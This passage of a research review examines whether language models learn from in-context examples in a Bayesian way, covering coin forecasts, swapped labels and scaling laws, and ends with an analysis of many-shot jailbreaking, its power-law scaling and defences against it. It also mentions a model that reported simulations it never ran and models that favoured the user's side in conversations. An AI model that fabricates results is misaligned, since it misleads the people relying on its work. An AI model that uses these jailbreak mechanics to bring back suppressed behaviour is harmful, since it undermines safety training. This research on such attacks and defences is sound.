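Chlon and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 7B on sequences of 256 coin tosses. When the tosses were shown in a single order, the model's forecasts differed from the Bayesian ones by 0.020 bits. Averaged over orders, they differed by about 0.002 bits on a closely related measure. But with so many tosses, copying the observed frequency would do almost as well. Short sequences better distinguish Bayesian forecasting from copying, because after two heads, for example, copying the frequency would rule out tails. With four tosses, the model's averaged forecasts were 0.13 bits closer to the Bayesian ones than to the observed frequency.

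Much of the order sensitivity came from the way a transformer numbers tokens by position. When Chlon and colleagues restarted the numbering at the beginning of each example, the variation between orders fell by a factor of 21 and accuracy fell slightly. The same change made performance much worse in a task where the first example had a special meaning. Averaging over orders therefore makes sense only when an example's position is irrelevant to the answer.

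The gains from averaging vary on ordinary benchmarks. Averaging over 16 orders of eight examples lowered the loss on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 0.7235 to 0.7212, with no clear change in accuracy. When models answered questions from shuffled pieces of evidence, averaging lowered the loss by 0.10 nats per token for Qwen2.5 7B but only 0.01 for Llama 3.1 8B.

This defence does not explain the results on invented data. For their martingale checks, Falck and colleagues shuffled the observed record before generating each path, which averaged over its order, and they still found violations. They also sampled whole paths, in which a model's errors become part of its input, whereas Chlon and colleagues score forecasts of only the next item after a given record, where small errors remain small. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) accounts for both problems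 when separating the two kinds of uncertainty, by averaging over orders and discarding invented data that look non-Bayesian.

The average over example orders is of limited use for steering, because a user normally sends one prompt, with its examples in one order, and the model's behaviour on that prompt may differ noticeably from the average.

### Results on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated Falck and colleagues' experiment on the leading models of 2025 or 2026. The closest study, *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. Each model answered the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in its context. The average forecast drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The drift shrank when the list started with a few answers the model had given independently,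 and when the model was fine-tuned to make its early forecasts match its later ones.

Kim and colleagues' accuracy figures cast doubt on their interpretation of the stable phase as the model's coherent belief. On a test of common sense, Llama answered 78% of questions correctly when asked directly, but its long runs of answers gave only 50% accuracy. Starting the runs with five independent answers brought accuracy back to 78%. Without them, the model settled on forecasts that agreed with one another but were much worse than its first answer. The instructions may have contributed to this, since they illustrated the format with a list of mixed letters.

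A model's forecasts can be inconsistent even when it cannot detect the order of its data. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to find the best-paying of several options by trial and error. The networks failed all but two of the martingale tests. A version that could not detect order still failed the martingale tests, and it also failed when the researchers changed individual rewards but kept each option's total the same. The results show that the deviations are real, but not that they matter much in practice. Each test used 5,000 samples, enough to detect very small deviations, and some of the networks made decisions nearly as good as those of a standard Bayesian method.

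*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) applied a different consistency test, which does not assume exchangeability, to seven leading models. Potash gave each model short records, such as the past accuracy of a news source. In separate conversations, he asked for the probability that a new claim was true, the probability that the source was careful, and the probability that the claim was true if the source was careful or if it was careless. By the law of total probability, the first answer should equal the average of the last two, weighted by the probabilities that the source is careful or careless. The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger gaps, which persisted when he reworded the questions. In every model, less consistent answers tended to be less accurate, so the test can help to identify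 unreliable forecasts even when the right answer is unknown.

These models reasoned before they answered, so their consistency may come from calculations in the text rather than from the network's direct forecasts. A model can also answer consistently and still give evidence the wrong weight. When Li and colleagues tested newer commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 treated 64 earlier tosses as worth about 64 new ones, whether they were given the full record or only its totals. GPT-6 Sol gave the totals only 55 to 73% of the weight it gave the full record.

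## Tests of how pretrained models weigh evidence against prior belief

A consistency test can show that a model's forecasts depart from Bayes' rule, but not whether the error comes from the starting belief or the response to evidence. To separate the two, researchers give pretrained models either problems with known answers, such as problems involving biased coins, or examples that contradict what the models learned in training.

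### Forecasts of biased coins

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested open models with up to 12 billion parameters. They gave each model an unfinished sentence such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", in 50 different wordings, and rescaled its probabilities for "heads" and "tails" to add up to one. They measured error by total variation distance, which for a coin is the gap between the model's probability of heads and the correct one. A model that gives heads 0.7 when the coin is fair has an error of 0.2.

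Every model favoured heads when the prompt contained no tosses. Gupta and colleagues call these priors poorly calibrated, which is true for real coins. But a good predictor of text should match how often people write "heads" after such a phrase, which may well be more than half the time. The bias is therefore not evidence against the optimality claim.

The researchers then added a statement such as "When I flip coins, they land on heads 20% of the time." Base models, which have had no post-training, mostly ignored the stated figure and kept giving heads a probability of about 60 to 80%. Instruction-tuned models did slightly better, mainly when the figure was 0 or 100%. Example tosses worked better than statements. Three tosses in the prompt made Llama 3.1 8B's forecasts much more accurate, although some error remained even after 100. Larger models did not learn more from the tosses. In a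 family of models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the largest had higher errors than the smaller ones in most cases.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that examples outweigh an explicit statement of the bias. They compared how far each moved the forecasts, but did not test the two in conflict, such as a stated 20% chance of heads alongside a record full of heads. A Bayesian who trusted the statement would give it as much weight as a great many tosses, so the base models either gave it very little credence or failed to apply it when predicting the next word. Li and colleagues had earlier found that a stated probability barely affected Llama 3.1 8B's prediction of a toss, but that the model relied on it when asked to estimate the coin's bias, which fits the second explanation.

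### Telling a strong prior from discounted evidence

If a forecast moves too little, the prior may be too strong or the evidence may count for too little. For a coin, these can be impossible to tell apart. Suppose the prior has mean m and is worth s tosses. After k heads in n tosses, the forecast is (sm + k)/(s + n). If each toss counts only as a fraction w of a toss, the forecast becomes

$$\frac{sm+wk}{s+wn}=\frac{(s/w)\,m+k}{(s/w)+n}$$

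which is what a prior worth s/w tosses would give with no discount. No series of next-toss forecasts can separate a constant discount from a stronger prior.

A discount on old evidence is different because it makes the order of the tosses matter. Gupta and colleagues generated sequences of 100 tosses in which the probability of heads was 0.75 for the first 50 and 0.25 for the rest. They compared the models' forecasts with a rule that keeps running counts of heads (a) and tails (b), and shrinks both by a factor γ before adding each new toss:

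$$a\leftarrow\gamma a+[\text{heads}],\qquad b\leftarrow\gamma b+[\text{tails}],\qquad \text{forecast}=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

The prior sets the starting counts, and γ = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating. The forecast before any tosses reveals the prior's mean, and the first few tosses reveal its strength. If the first forecast is 0.7, a single tails lowers it to 0.35 when the prior is worth one toss but only to 0.69 when it is worth a hundred. The value of γ shows most clearly after the coin changes. Suppose that 38 of the first 50 tosses are heads, then two of the next ten, evenly spread in each case:

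| Forecaster | Forecast after 50 tosses | Forecast after 60 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior, no discount | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Prior worth 50 tosses with mean 0.7, no discount | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Uniform prior, γ = 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.36 |

The fitted γ was 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-2, 0.69 for Mistral 7B, 0.49 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.33 for OLMoE. These are heavy discounts, though Gupta and colleagues call them slight. The weights of all past tosses add up to at most 1/(1 − γ), so a model with a γ of 0.88 never has more than about eight tosses' worth of evidence, and one with a γ of 0.33 has about one and a half. The values also fit poorly with the paper's conclusion that the models' errors come mainly from bad priors, because at a γ of 0.88 the prior's counts shrink to 28% of their original size after ten tosses. If a coin landed heads 75% of the time, a forecaster with that γ would keep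 varying around 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.11, however many tosses it saw, which could explain some of the error that remained after 100 tosses.

The coin did change in this test, so a Bayesian who thought a change possible would also give recent tosses more weight. A long record from a single coin would be more informative, because a Bayesian could learn from it that changes are rare and discount older tosses less, which a fixed γ does not allow.

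Gupta and colleagues also report that instruction tuning generally lowers γ. It fell from 0.88 to 0.47 in Llama and from 0.49 to 0.31 in Gemma, but rose from 0.69 to 0.91 in Mistral. Three pairs of models are too few to establish a trend.

### Larger models that overshoot

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave 100 coin tosses to seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and asked for a prediction after each toss. All seven models generally moved their predictions in the right direction, but the smaller ones often stayed too close to 50% and the larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 100%. The smaller models' results also depended on whether the tosses arrived in one message or one per turn of a conversation.

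Discounting old tosses would not cause this overshoot, since it makes forecasts vary more but leaves their average near the coin's true rate. A prior that allowed only heavily biased coins could cause it, but so could the wording of the question, which asked the models to "predict the next flip" by choosing an option. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best answer is always heads, so a high probability of choosing "heads" may reflect a sensible choice of answer rather than an extreme belief about the coin. Gupta and colleagues largely avoided this problem by giving the models unfinished sentences to complete.

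In a second task, the models had to use a user's film ratings to identify which of four types the user belonged to and predict their rating of another film. The larger models were better at identifying the type, but this did not reliably improve their predictions. The models were bound to fall somewhat short of the Bayesian reference, because they received only each type's average ratings while the reference used the full distributions. Still, a model that infers a latent concept correctly may not make full use of it.

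### Functions drawn from a known prior

Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, gave language models up to 49 input-output pairs from an unknown function in each prompt and asked them to predict the output for a new input. The functions came from Gaussian processes with four kernels. A kernel specifies how strongly a function's values at two inputs are related, and so how smooth the function is. Two kernels gave smooth functions and two gave jagged ones.

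The researchers compared three Qwen-3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, against two references. Gaussian-process regression, the Bayesian method for functions of this kind, represented the best achievable error. A nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the output of the closest input in the prompt, represented simple recall. The models' errors were well below the nearest-neighbour rule's and generally approached the regression's as the number of examples grew. The two larger models did better than the smallest but did not differ significantly from each other.

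Beating the nearest-neighbour rule is weak evidence of learning, because the rule does no better than ignoring the examples and always answering zero, the average value of the functions. The paper gives a variance of 0.001 for both the functions and the noise, so always answering zero gives an error variance of 0.002. Copying the neighbour's output gives the same error variance even if the neighbour has exactly the same input, because the error combines the noise of two observations. The model's error also steadily approaches the regression's, which is much stronger evidence.

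For some functions, the models' errors were lower than the supposed minimum. No predictor can, on average, beat exact Bayesian inference with the correct prior, so either these differences were due to chance or the regression was not quite optimal.

Akata and colleagues also tried to infer the models' own priors by finding which kernel made their predictions most probable. For functions of one variable, a jagged kernel fit best. But the jagged kernel also fit best when they tested the method on Gaussian processes with a smooth kernel, because its wider forecasts leave room for more kinds of prediction. Correcting for this made smoother kernels fit better in some cases, although the models' priors still seemed to favour functions that vary over short distances. The method's failure on a known prior is a warning for anyone who infers priors from behaviour.

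Fine-tuning on smooth functions lowered the errors on new smooth functions. Supervised training on the correct outputs tended to worsen the 8-billion-parameter model's fit to jagged functions. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded accurate predictions, improved the fit to both kinds.

### Random labels

Models have few prior associations with coins and functions, but a label such as "positive" already has a meaning. Researchers can therefore change the labels in a prompt to see whether a model follows the examples or its earlier training.

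The random-label result mentioned earlier comes from *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022). With 16 examples per prompt, random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points across 26 datasets. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The "12 models" were six models with up to 175 billion parameters, each scored in two ways, by the probability of the label given the text and by the probability of the text given the label. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered performance by 5 to 16 points under the first method. The examples hardly helped when they had no labels or consisted only of labels.

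There were exceptions. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, lost nearly 10 points in classification when every label was wrong, and nearly 14 on one financial dataset when the labels were random. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that random labels hurt performance considerably on almost all its datasets when the examples were chosen to resemble the question. The label of a very similar case is more informative, so it makes sense that an error in it would matter more.

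### Swapped labels

Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, reversed the labels, so positive reviews were labeled "negative". They scored the answers against the true labels, so an accuracy below 50% means the model followed the swap. With 16 examples of each class, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models hardly changed their answers, and the GPT-3 models fell no lower than chance. When the labels were meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", large models lost little accuracy and small ones lost much more.

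Instruction tuning made Google's PaLM models better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" but less likely to follow swapped labels. The tuned models never followed swaps more often than chance, while the original models' accuracy against the true labels fell as low as 31% because they followed the swaps. Instruction tuning does not always have this effect, since text-davinci-002 was also trained to follow instructions and can follow swapped labels. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) found that fine-tuning on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability to follow swaps, even though the training included no swapped labels.

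Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested newer models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct classified 90.4% of film reviews correctly with no examples, 92.5% with eight correctly labeled examples and 47.4% with eight whose labels were swapped. Krishna Kumar concludes that a few examples cannot reverse the meaning of labels in models of this size. But more examples might have completed the reversal. Wei and colleagues used four times as many for tasks with two classes, and accuracy on Krishna Kumar's sentiment tasks was still falling as swapped examples were added. It fell by 5 to 10 points with one and by more than 40 with eight.

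*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that models use the labels in a prompt and can learn new tasks from them, but that no number of examples fully overcame the label relationships from pretraining. It also found that labels closer to the question had more influence. A discount on older examples could explain both results if the prior does not fade. For example, if each example counts half as much as the one after it (γ = 0.5), the evidence can never exceed two examples' worth, however long the prompt, so a strong enough prior would always outweigh it.

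### A Bayesian explanation of both results

Suppose a model considers three concepts for the labels in a set of reviews. The share of labels that are right is 90% under the ordinary concept, 10% under the swapped concept, and 50% under the careless concept.

If eight of 16 labels are right and eight are wrong, they cancel out as evidence between the ordinary and the swapped concept. The ordinary concept remains more probable because its prior is higher, so random labels do little harm. If all the labels are wrong, each one multiplies the odds on the swapped concept by nine. Starting from odds of 1 to 10,000, the swapped concept becomes more probable than the ordinary one after five examples.

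The careless concept makes the random-label result harder to interpret. Eight right and eight wrong labels favour it over the ordinary concept by about 3,500 to 1. If its prior odds were 1 to 1,000, a Bayesian would then consider careless labelling more likely than not, and would give the correct answer to the next question a probability of 0.59, down from about 0.90. The correct answer would still be the most probable one, and Min and colleagues scored only the most probable answer, so accuracy would not fall. Their result is therefore consistent with both a model that ignores the labels and one that infers that they are unreliable.

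### Has either result tested the explanation?

I chose these numbers to fit.

Neither experiment fixes the prior odds on the swapped concept or the weight of each label, so a Bayesian explanation has to assume them. Some of the models that Min and colleagues tested kept nearly all the benefit of the examples even when every label was wrong. If each of 16 wrong labels is worth a factor of nine, the prior odds on the swapped concept would have to be below one in 10¹⁵ to explain this result. Otherwise, each label would have to count for much less. To explain the result for text-davinci-002, the prior odds would have to be much higher, or each label would have to count for more.

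The effect of model size is also hard for the Bayesian account to explain. Wei and colleagues point out that larger models presumably have stronger expectations about what labels mean, which should make those expectations harder to override. A Bayesian can reply that small models cannot represent the swapped concept, much as the networks in Dalal and colleagues' experiments behaved as if rotations had a prior of zero. That is plausible, but nobody derived it in advance. The rival account, gradient descent starting from a pretrained classifier, also fits the results, because random labels would not change the classifier in any consistent direction, while enough swapped labels would reverse it.

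Prompts that mix correct and swapped labels would test the Bayesian account properly. With the numbers above and 32 examples, a Bayesian model would still answer normally if 18 labels were swapped, but would reverse its answers at 19. Wei and colleagues varied the share of swapped labels, so a researcher could use some of their prompts to estimate the prior and the weight of each label, then predict the results on the others. Neither they nor Min and colleagues made such a prediction, so their results are compatible with the Bayesian account but don't test it strongly.

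As further support, the Stanford AI Lab post cites the finding that GPT-J did better at arithmetic on numbers that were common in its training data. The post suggests that familiar terms make the task easier to identify. But the model may have learned more sums with those numbers, which would help even if it already knew which task it was doing.

*Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) tested a model on an invented operation that adds two numbers and then adds one more, so that 3 and 4 give 8. The model tended to fall back on ordinary addition when given few examples and learned the new rule when given more. A Bayesian who expected error-free examples would reject ordinary addition after the first one, because 3 + 4 is not 8. A Bayesian who expected some mistakes could reject it later. The number of examples needed to switch to the new rule therefore depends on the assumed error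 rate as well as on the prior.

### Solving a stated probability problem

In these experiments, the evidence changes a model's answers without anyone asking it to apply Bayes' rule. If researchers instead state the prior and likelihoods in words and ask for the posterior, a model can solve the problem with methods it learned from textbooks, so success reveals little about how examples change its behaviour.

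Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented worlds with eight classes of protein and told models how likely each measurement was for each class. Models that had to answer without reasoning first were far from the correct posterior. By the end, they gave the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability than a Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, recent open models came very close to the correct posterior, and their remaining errors were mostly calculation mistakes. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly but reported results from simulations it had not run. It matched the Bayesian agent when it could run Python code.

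Filbry and colleagues also checked whether models gave compatible probabilities to related events, such as a film scoring above one threshold and the same film scoring above a higher one. When they asked about each event in a separate conversation, most models contradicted themselves in more than half the cases. Within a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 31B in one case out of 30. This agrees with Li and colleagues' conclusion that models rely on text they can re-read.

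Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, tested two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models were told that one of two people, a man and a woman, was a doctor and the other a nurse, and that one of them had performed surgery. They had to state the prior, the likelihoods and the posterior. The posteriors were close to those Bayes' rule gives from the models' own priors and likelihoods, but they depended on the order of the questions. All 210 of Claude's posteriors were 100% when it stated the likelihoods first, but the median was 95% when it stated them last.

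The "hypocrisy" in the title refers to a second task. A man and a woman had both performed surgery, and a person judged the man more likely to be a doctor. Both models rated this judgement unfair and inaccurate, more harshly than human participants did. Vitali and Banaji consider this inconsistent, because the models had just used base rates in a similar problem about pilots. But in the first experiment, the models almost always put the chance of a nurse performing surgery at exactly zero. On that assumption, anyone who has performed surgery is certainly a doctor, so the man and the woman are equally likely to be one, and the person's judgement was wrong.

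### Training a model to update implicitly

Training can improve implicit updating as well. In the flight-recommendation experiment by Tsvilodub and colleagues, the model trained to imitate a Bayesian assistant agreed with the assistant more often than the model trained on users' true choices did. Its mistakes also followed the assistant's ranking more closely. When it was wrong, it gave the assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and the assistant's last choice 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the other model. Shuffling the earlier rounds did not significantly change either model's accuracy.

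The assistant's guesses were better training material than the truth, probably because they always follow from the evidence, whereas a user's choice can depend on preferences that the evidence has not yet revealed. Transferring internal beliefs from the first model to the second raised the second's agreement with the assistant, but not to the level of the first. The training had therefore improved both the model's beliefs and how it used them.

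### From coins and labels to ordinary prompts

In the coin and function experiments, researchers know how probable each concept makes the evidence. In a long conversation, or a prompt with hundreds of examples of bad behaviour, nobody knows which concepts the model distinguishes or how strongly each sentence favours one over another. Numbers from the simple tasks are unlikely to hold for these longer prompts. The fitted γ varied almost threefold between base models on the same coin tosses, and a value measured on single words such as "heads" may not apply to examples several paragraphs long.

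Some tests don't require a known posterior. Samanta and colleagues rewrote descriptions of the same medical symptoms as if by patients who exaggerated them or played them down, and accounts of the same personal conflicts as if by writers who admitted fault or defended themselves. A reader who allowed for these styles would reach the same verdict each time. They also compared models that took part in a conversation with models that only read the same evidence. Taking part made the models favour the user's side in the personal conflicts and assess medical urgency less accurately. The comparison can't establish whether this reflects a failure to weigh evidence or post-training that rewards agreeable replies.

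Researchers can also take the likelihoods from the model itself. In a guessing game about animals, Filbry and colleagues asked models how probable each answer was for each animal, combined these figures using Bayes' rule, and compared the result with the models' direct estimates after all the answers. With reasoning, the best model stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. Researchers could do the same with personas or tasks in natural text. This approach would help predict behaviour only if the stated likelihoods drive the model's responses, and Llama's conflicting answers about the same coin are a reason to doubt that they do.

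## How examples bring back behaviour that safety training suppressed

Many-shot jailbreaks offer a test of the Bayesian account on long prompts of natural text. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) found that the effect follows a power law in the number of examples, up to hundreds of them. It also found that safety training changed the effect's starting level but not the exponent of the power law. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) found the same power law in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

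The law describes the model's loss on an unwanted response (−log of its probability). After n examples the loss is roughly

$$L(n)=C\,n^{-a}$$

This power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. C sets the line's height and the exponent a sets its slope. If a is 0.5, four times as many examples halve the loss. Safety training raised the line without flattening it, so a longer prompt could still overcome the training.

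Bayes' rule suggests why safety training might make an unwanted behaviour less likely at the start without changing how much each example shifts the model towards it. This would happen if training lowered the prior on the behaviour but left the evidence from each example unchanged.

### The Bayesian scaling law

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this idea into a curve that they could fit to data. Suppose a model considers several tasks, where task m has prior ρₘ and gives each example a probability pₘ. After n examples, the posterior on task m is proportional to ρₘpₘⁿ, and the posterior predictive is

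$$P(\text{next}\mid n)=\frac{\sum_m \rho_m\,p_m^{\,n+1}}{\sum_m \rho_m\,p_m^{\,n}}$$

This assumes that all examples carry the same evidence. Real examples vary in length and content, so Arora and colleagues multiply n by a fitted coefficient K. They also simplify the law by giving all the other tasks a single shared probability, which leaves

$$P(\text{next}\mid n)=\frac{\rho^+(P^+)^{Kn+1}+\rho^-(P^-)^{Kn+1}}{\rho^+(P^+)^{Kn}+\rho^-(P^-)^{Kn}}$$

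Each parameter controls a different part of the curve:

- ρ⁺ is the prior on the task that the examples come from, and ρ⁻ is the prior on everything else. A lower ρ⁺ moves the curve to the right without changing its shape.
- P⁺ is the probability of such an example under its own task. The curve levels off at this value.
- P⁻ is its probability under the other tasks. The curve starts close to this value if ρ⁺ is small.
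- K is the efficiency of learning. A value of 0.5 means that the model needs twice as many examples for the same change.

The log odds on the task are log(ρ⁺/ρ⁻) + Kn log(P⁺/P⁻), so each example raises them by the same amount. K scales the effect of every example equally, like the power α in the α-posterior, whereas the factor γ in the coin experiments discounted only the older ones. With the pessimist's numbers (priors of 0.001 and 0.999, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and K = 1), the law gives a predicted probability of 0.71 after seven examples, matching the earlier table.

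### GINC models before and after post-training

Arora and colleagues first fitted the law to small transformers trained on GINC, the artificial language with five equally likely concepts. Networks with fewer than three layers did not learn in context. For the others, the fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, like the true priors, and K was higher when the examples were longer. These results support the law more strongly than a close fit alone would, because the researchers knew the true priors but did not use them in the fit.

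They then imitated safety training by fine-tuning the networks on text from only one of the five concepts. Once fine-tuning passed a threshold, the fitted prior shifted abruptly to that concept. Larger networks needed more fine-tuning to reach the threshold. Small amounts of fine-tuning mainly changed the prior, and examples could still bring the other concepts back. Larger amounts also lowered P⁺ for the other concepts, which means the networks had begun to lose their knowledge of those concepts.

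Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one output over another, had broader effects, lowering P⁺ even for the favoured concept. This can happen because DPO rewards only an increase in the ratio between the two outputs' probabilities. If the probability of the preferred output falls from 0.6 to 0.4 while that of the other falls from 0.3 to 0.05, the ratio rises from 2 to 8 and the training loss improves. As DPO continued, the Bayesian law and all its rivals fitted the curves less well.

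So on GINC the claim that post-training changes only the prior holds for light fine-tuning, but not for heavy fine-tuning or DPO.

### Language models with 1 to 405 billion parameters

Arora and colleagues next tested seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models, using examples from two reasoning benchmarks, three personality questionnaires and a set of harmful requests. They filled each model's context window but discarded the last tenth, where many models performed worse.

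The table gives the errors of the Bayesian law and three alternatives, each as a fraction of the average probability. The bounded power law is nearly flat over the first few examples, and the logistic curve is S-shaped when plotted against the log of the number of examples.

| Curve | GINC, all points | GINC, later points predicted from the first 5% | GINC after fine-tuning | GINC after DPO | Seven language models |
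|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.0279 | 0.0493 | 0.0704 | 0.0852 | 0.163 |
| Power law | 0.0274 | 0.0621 | 0.0695 | 0.0847 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.0272 | 0.1138 | 0.0687 | 0.0839 | 0.164 |
| Logistic | 0.0268 | 0.0814 | 0.0684 | 0.0834 | 0.160 |

Finally, Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. In the fitted law, instruction tuning lowered the prior on harmful behaviour and on the three undesirable personality traits, but the posterior still approached one as examples accumulated. They conclude that alignment made the behaviour less probable at the start but no harder to learn from examples, perhaps because instruction tuning uses far less computation than pretraining.

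### What a good fit proves

The Bayesian law was the best of the four at predicting the rest of a GINC curve from its beginning. When fitted to all the points, it was slightly worse than the logistic curve. On the language models, that difference was statistically significant, but the Bayesian law did not differ significantly from the two power laws. The errors on language models were about six times as large as on the original GINC networks. Arora and colleagues therefore say that the models' behaviour is compatible with a Bayesian interpretation, but do not claim to have proved it.

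Even a perfect fit would not rule out other explanations. The Bayesian law follows from any process in which each example adds a fixed amount to the log odds and the forecast moves between a floor and a ceiling as the log odds change. An internal learning process could do this without representing a posterior. The success at prediction is more informative than the fit, but GINC is a favourable setting because its text does come from a few fixed concepts.

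The comparison of the two Llama versions also has a weakness. Before a curve bends towards its ceiling, halving the prior has almost the same effect as halving the gap between P⁺ and P⁻ while raising K enough to keep the evidence per example unchanged. In this part of the curve, a model that had become less willing to misbehave even under the harmful concept could therefore look like one with a lower prior. Telling the two apart requires prompts with enough examples to pass the bend. In addition, the posteriors that approach one were calculated from the fitted law, not observed.

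The power law doesn't settle the matter either. For a rare behaviour, the loss of a Bayesian choosing between two concepts would change little at first and then fall steeply, while a power law falls fastest over the first few examples. But researchers usually average over many questions. If each question has its own transition point, the average falls much more gradually than any single curve and could resemble a power law.

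### Why a much lower prior adds few examples

If safety training does mainly change the prior, a few more examples can offset even a large cut in the prior odds. In the earlier example, it took seven gloomy forecasts to make habitual pessimism more likely than not. Suppose training cuts the prior odds a thousandfold, from 1 to 999 to 1 to 999,000. Each forecast still triples the odds, so they are 531,441 to 999,000 after twelve forecasts and 1,594,323 to 999,000 after thirteen. The thousandfold cut therefore raises the number of forecasts needed from 7 to 13, and another would raise it to 19.

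Halving the weight of each example (K = 0.5) would also raise the number of examples needed from 7 to 13. For a behaviour that already took 100 examples to bring out, halving the weight would double the number to 200, while a thousandfold cut would still add only about six in this case. If examples carried no weight, adding more would never bring the behaviour out.

If safety training raises C, the power law predicts that it multiplies the number of examples needed to reach any given loss. With a = 0.5, doubling C quadruples that number. Suppose two levels of an unwanted behaviour took 10 and 100 examples before training. Under the power law, they might take 40 and 400 afterwards. If training instead lowered the prior and this added 30 examples to the first level, it would also add 30 to the second, for totals of 40 and 130. Measuring several levels before and after the same training would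 show which prediction is more accurate.

### Can a long enough prompt bring out any remaining behaviour?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a general version of this result. They split the model's distribution over text into a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$$

Here α is the prior on bad behaviour. Each sentence has a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The theorem states that some prompt brings the model's average score to within ε of the bad component's level or below it, and that this prompt needs no more than

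$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

sentences. β is the least evidence, in nats, that a typical sentence from the bad component provides against the good one. The reasoning is the same as in the pessimist example. Text typical of the bad component adds at least β to its log odds per sentence on average, and the starting deficit is about log(1/α). Because the deficit is only a logarithm, even a tiny α gives a fairly short prompt.

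In the pessimist example, α is 0.001. A typical pessimist sometimes writes a cheerful forecast, so the average evidence per forecast is 0.79 nats instead of 1.1. If each forecast counts as one sentence and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 14 forecasts.

The theorem rests on three assumptions:

1. The prior α is above zero.
2. The two components remain distinguishable. However long the text from the bad component already is, its next sentence must still provide more than β nats of evidence on average.
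3. The bad component stays bad after every possible prompt.

The first assumption is easy to satisfy, since training rarely removes a behaviour completely. The other two are much harder to satisfy. If a model has learned from its training data that bad behaviour is often followed by a return to good behaviour, it may have no component that stays bad after every prompt. The theorem would then not apply, even though the model still gives every bad sentence some probability. A model's context window can also protect it if the required prompt is too long to fit.

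Wolf and colleagues extend the result to three common precautions. Starting the prompt with text that encourages good behaviour raises the required length in proportion to the length of that text. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies count as evidence for the good component, so the user has to outweigh those too. Generating n answers and choosing the best adds only (log n)/β sentences to the required length. With β = 20, choosing among 100 answers adds about a quarter of a sentence.

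The value of 20 comes from experiments on Llama 2 13B. Nobody can extract the two components from a model, so Wolf and colleagues used the ordinary chat version as the good component and a version fine-tuned to be disagreeable as the bad one. From the difference between the two models' predictions, they estimated that the switch should come after about three sentences, which was close to what they observed. The default system prompt delayed it by about one sentence. The results cover only a mild trait in an old model, and the fine-tuned version may differ from any component inside the original.

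One of their preliminary results suggests that safety training may change more than the prior. They estimated that β was five times as large in the chat model as in the pretrained one, and propose that training with human feedback may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish. In the pessimist example, suppose that training cuts the prior odds a thousandfold and also makes everyone else write gloomy forecasts 3% of the time instead of 30%. Each gloomy forecast now multiplies the odds by 30, so five are enough to make pessimism more likely than not, compared with seven before training. If this happens in real models, a very consistent assistant could be easier to push out of character than a less consistent one. Arora and colleagues found no such increase in learnability in Llama 3.1 8B, but the two groups used different models and estimated the evidence in different ways.

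### Training that changes the weight of examples

The effect of safety training depends on the training data. Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 conversations. Some contained many examples of an assistant giving harmful answers or insulting the user, followed by an appropriate reply. Others, included to preserve the model's abilities, were ordinary conversations and harmless tasks that the model had to learn from examples.

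This training made the fitted line much flatter. For insults, its slope went from −0.013 to 0.001, so adding examples no longer made an insult more likely. The line also became flat or rose slightly for harmful questions from two sources that the training had not used. With up to 48 examples in the prompt, jailbreaks almost disappeared. The model could still learn harmless tasks from examples, and it refused fewer harmless requests than before.

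Ackerman and Panickssery also tested a second defence, which removes from the user's text the markers that separate the speakers' turns. This alone prevented jailbreaks on three of the four datasets, and combining the two defences worked best. For one set of harmful questions the slope did not reach zero, but they estimated that jailbreaks would begin at about 256 examples, which would need four times the model's context window of 8,192 tokens.

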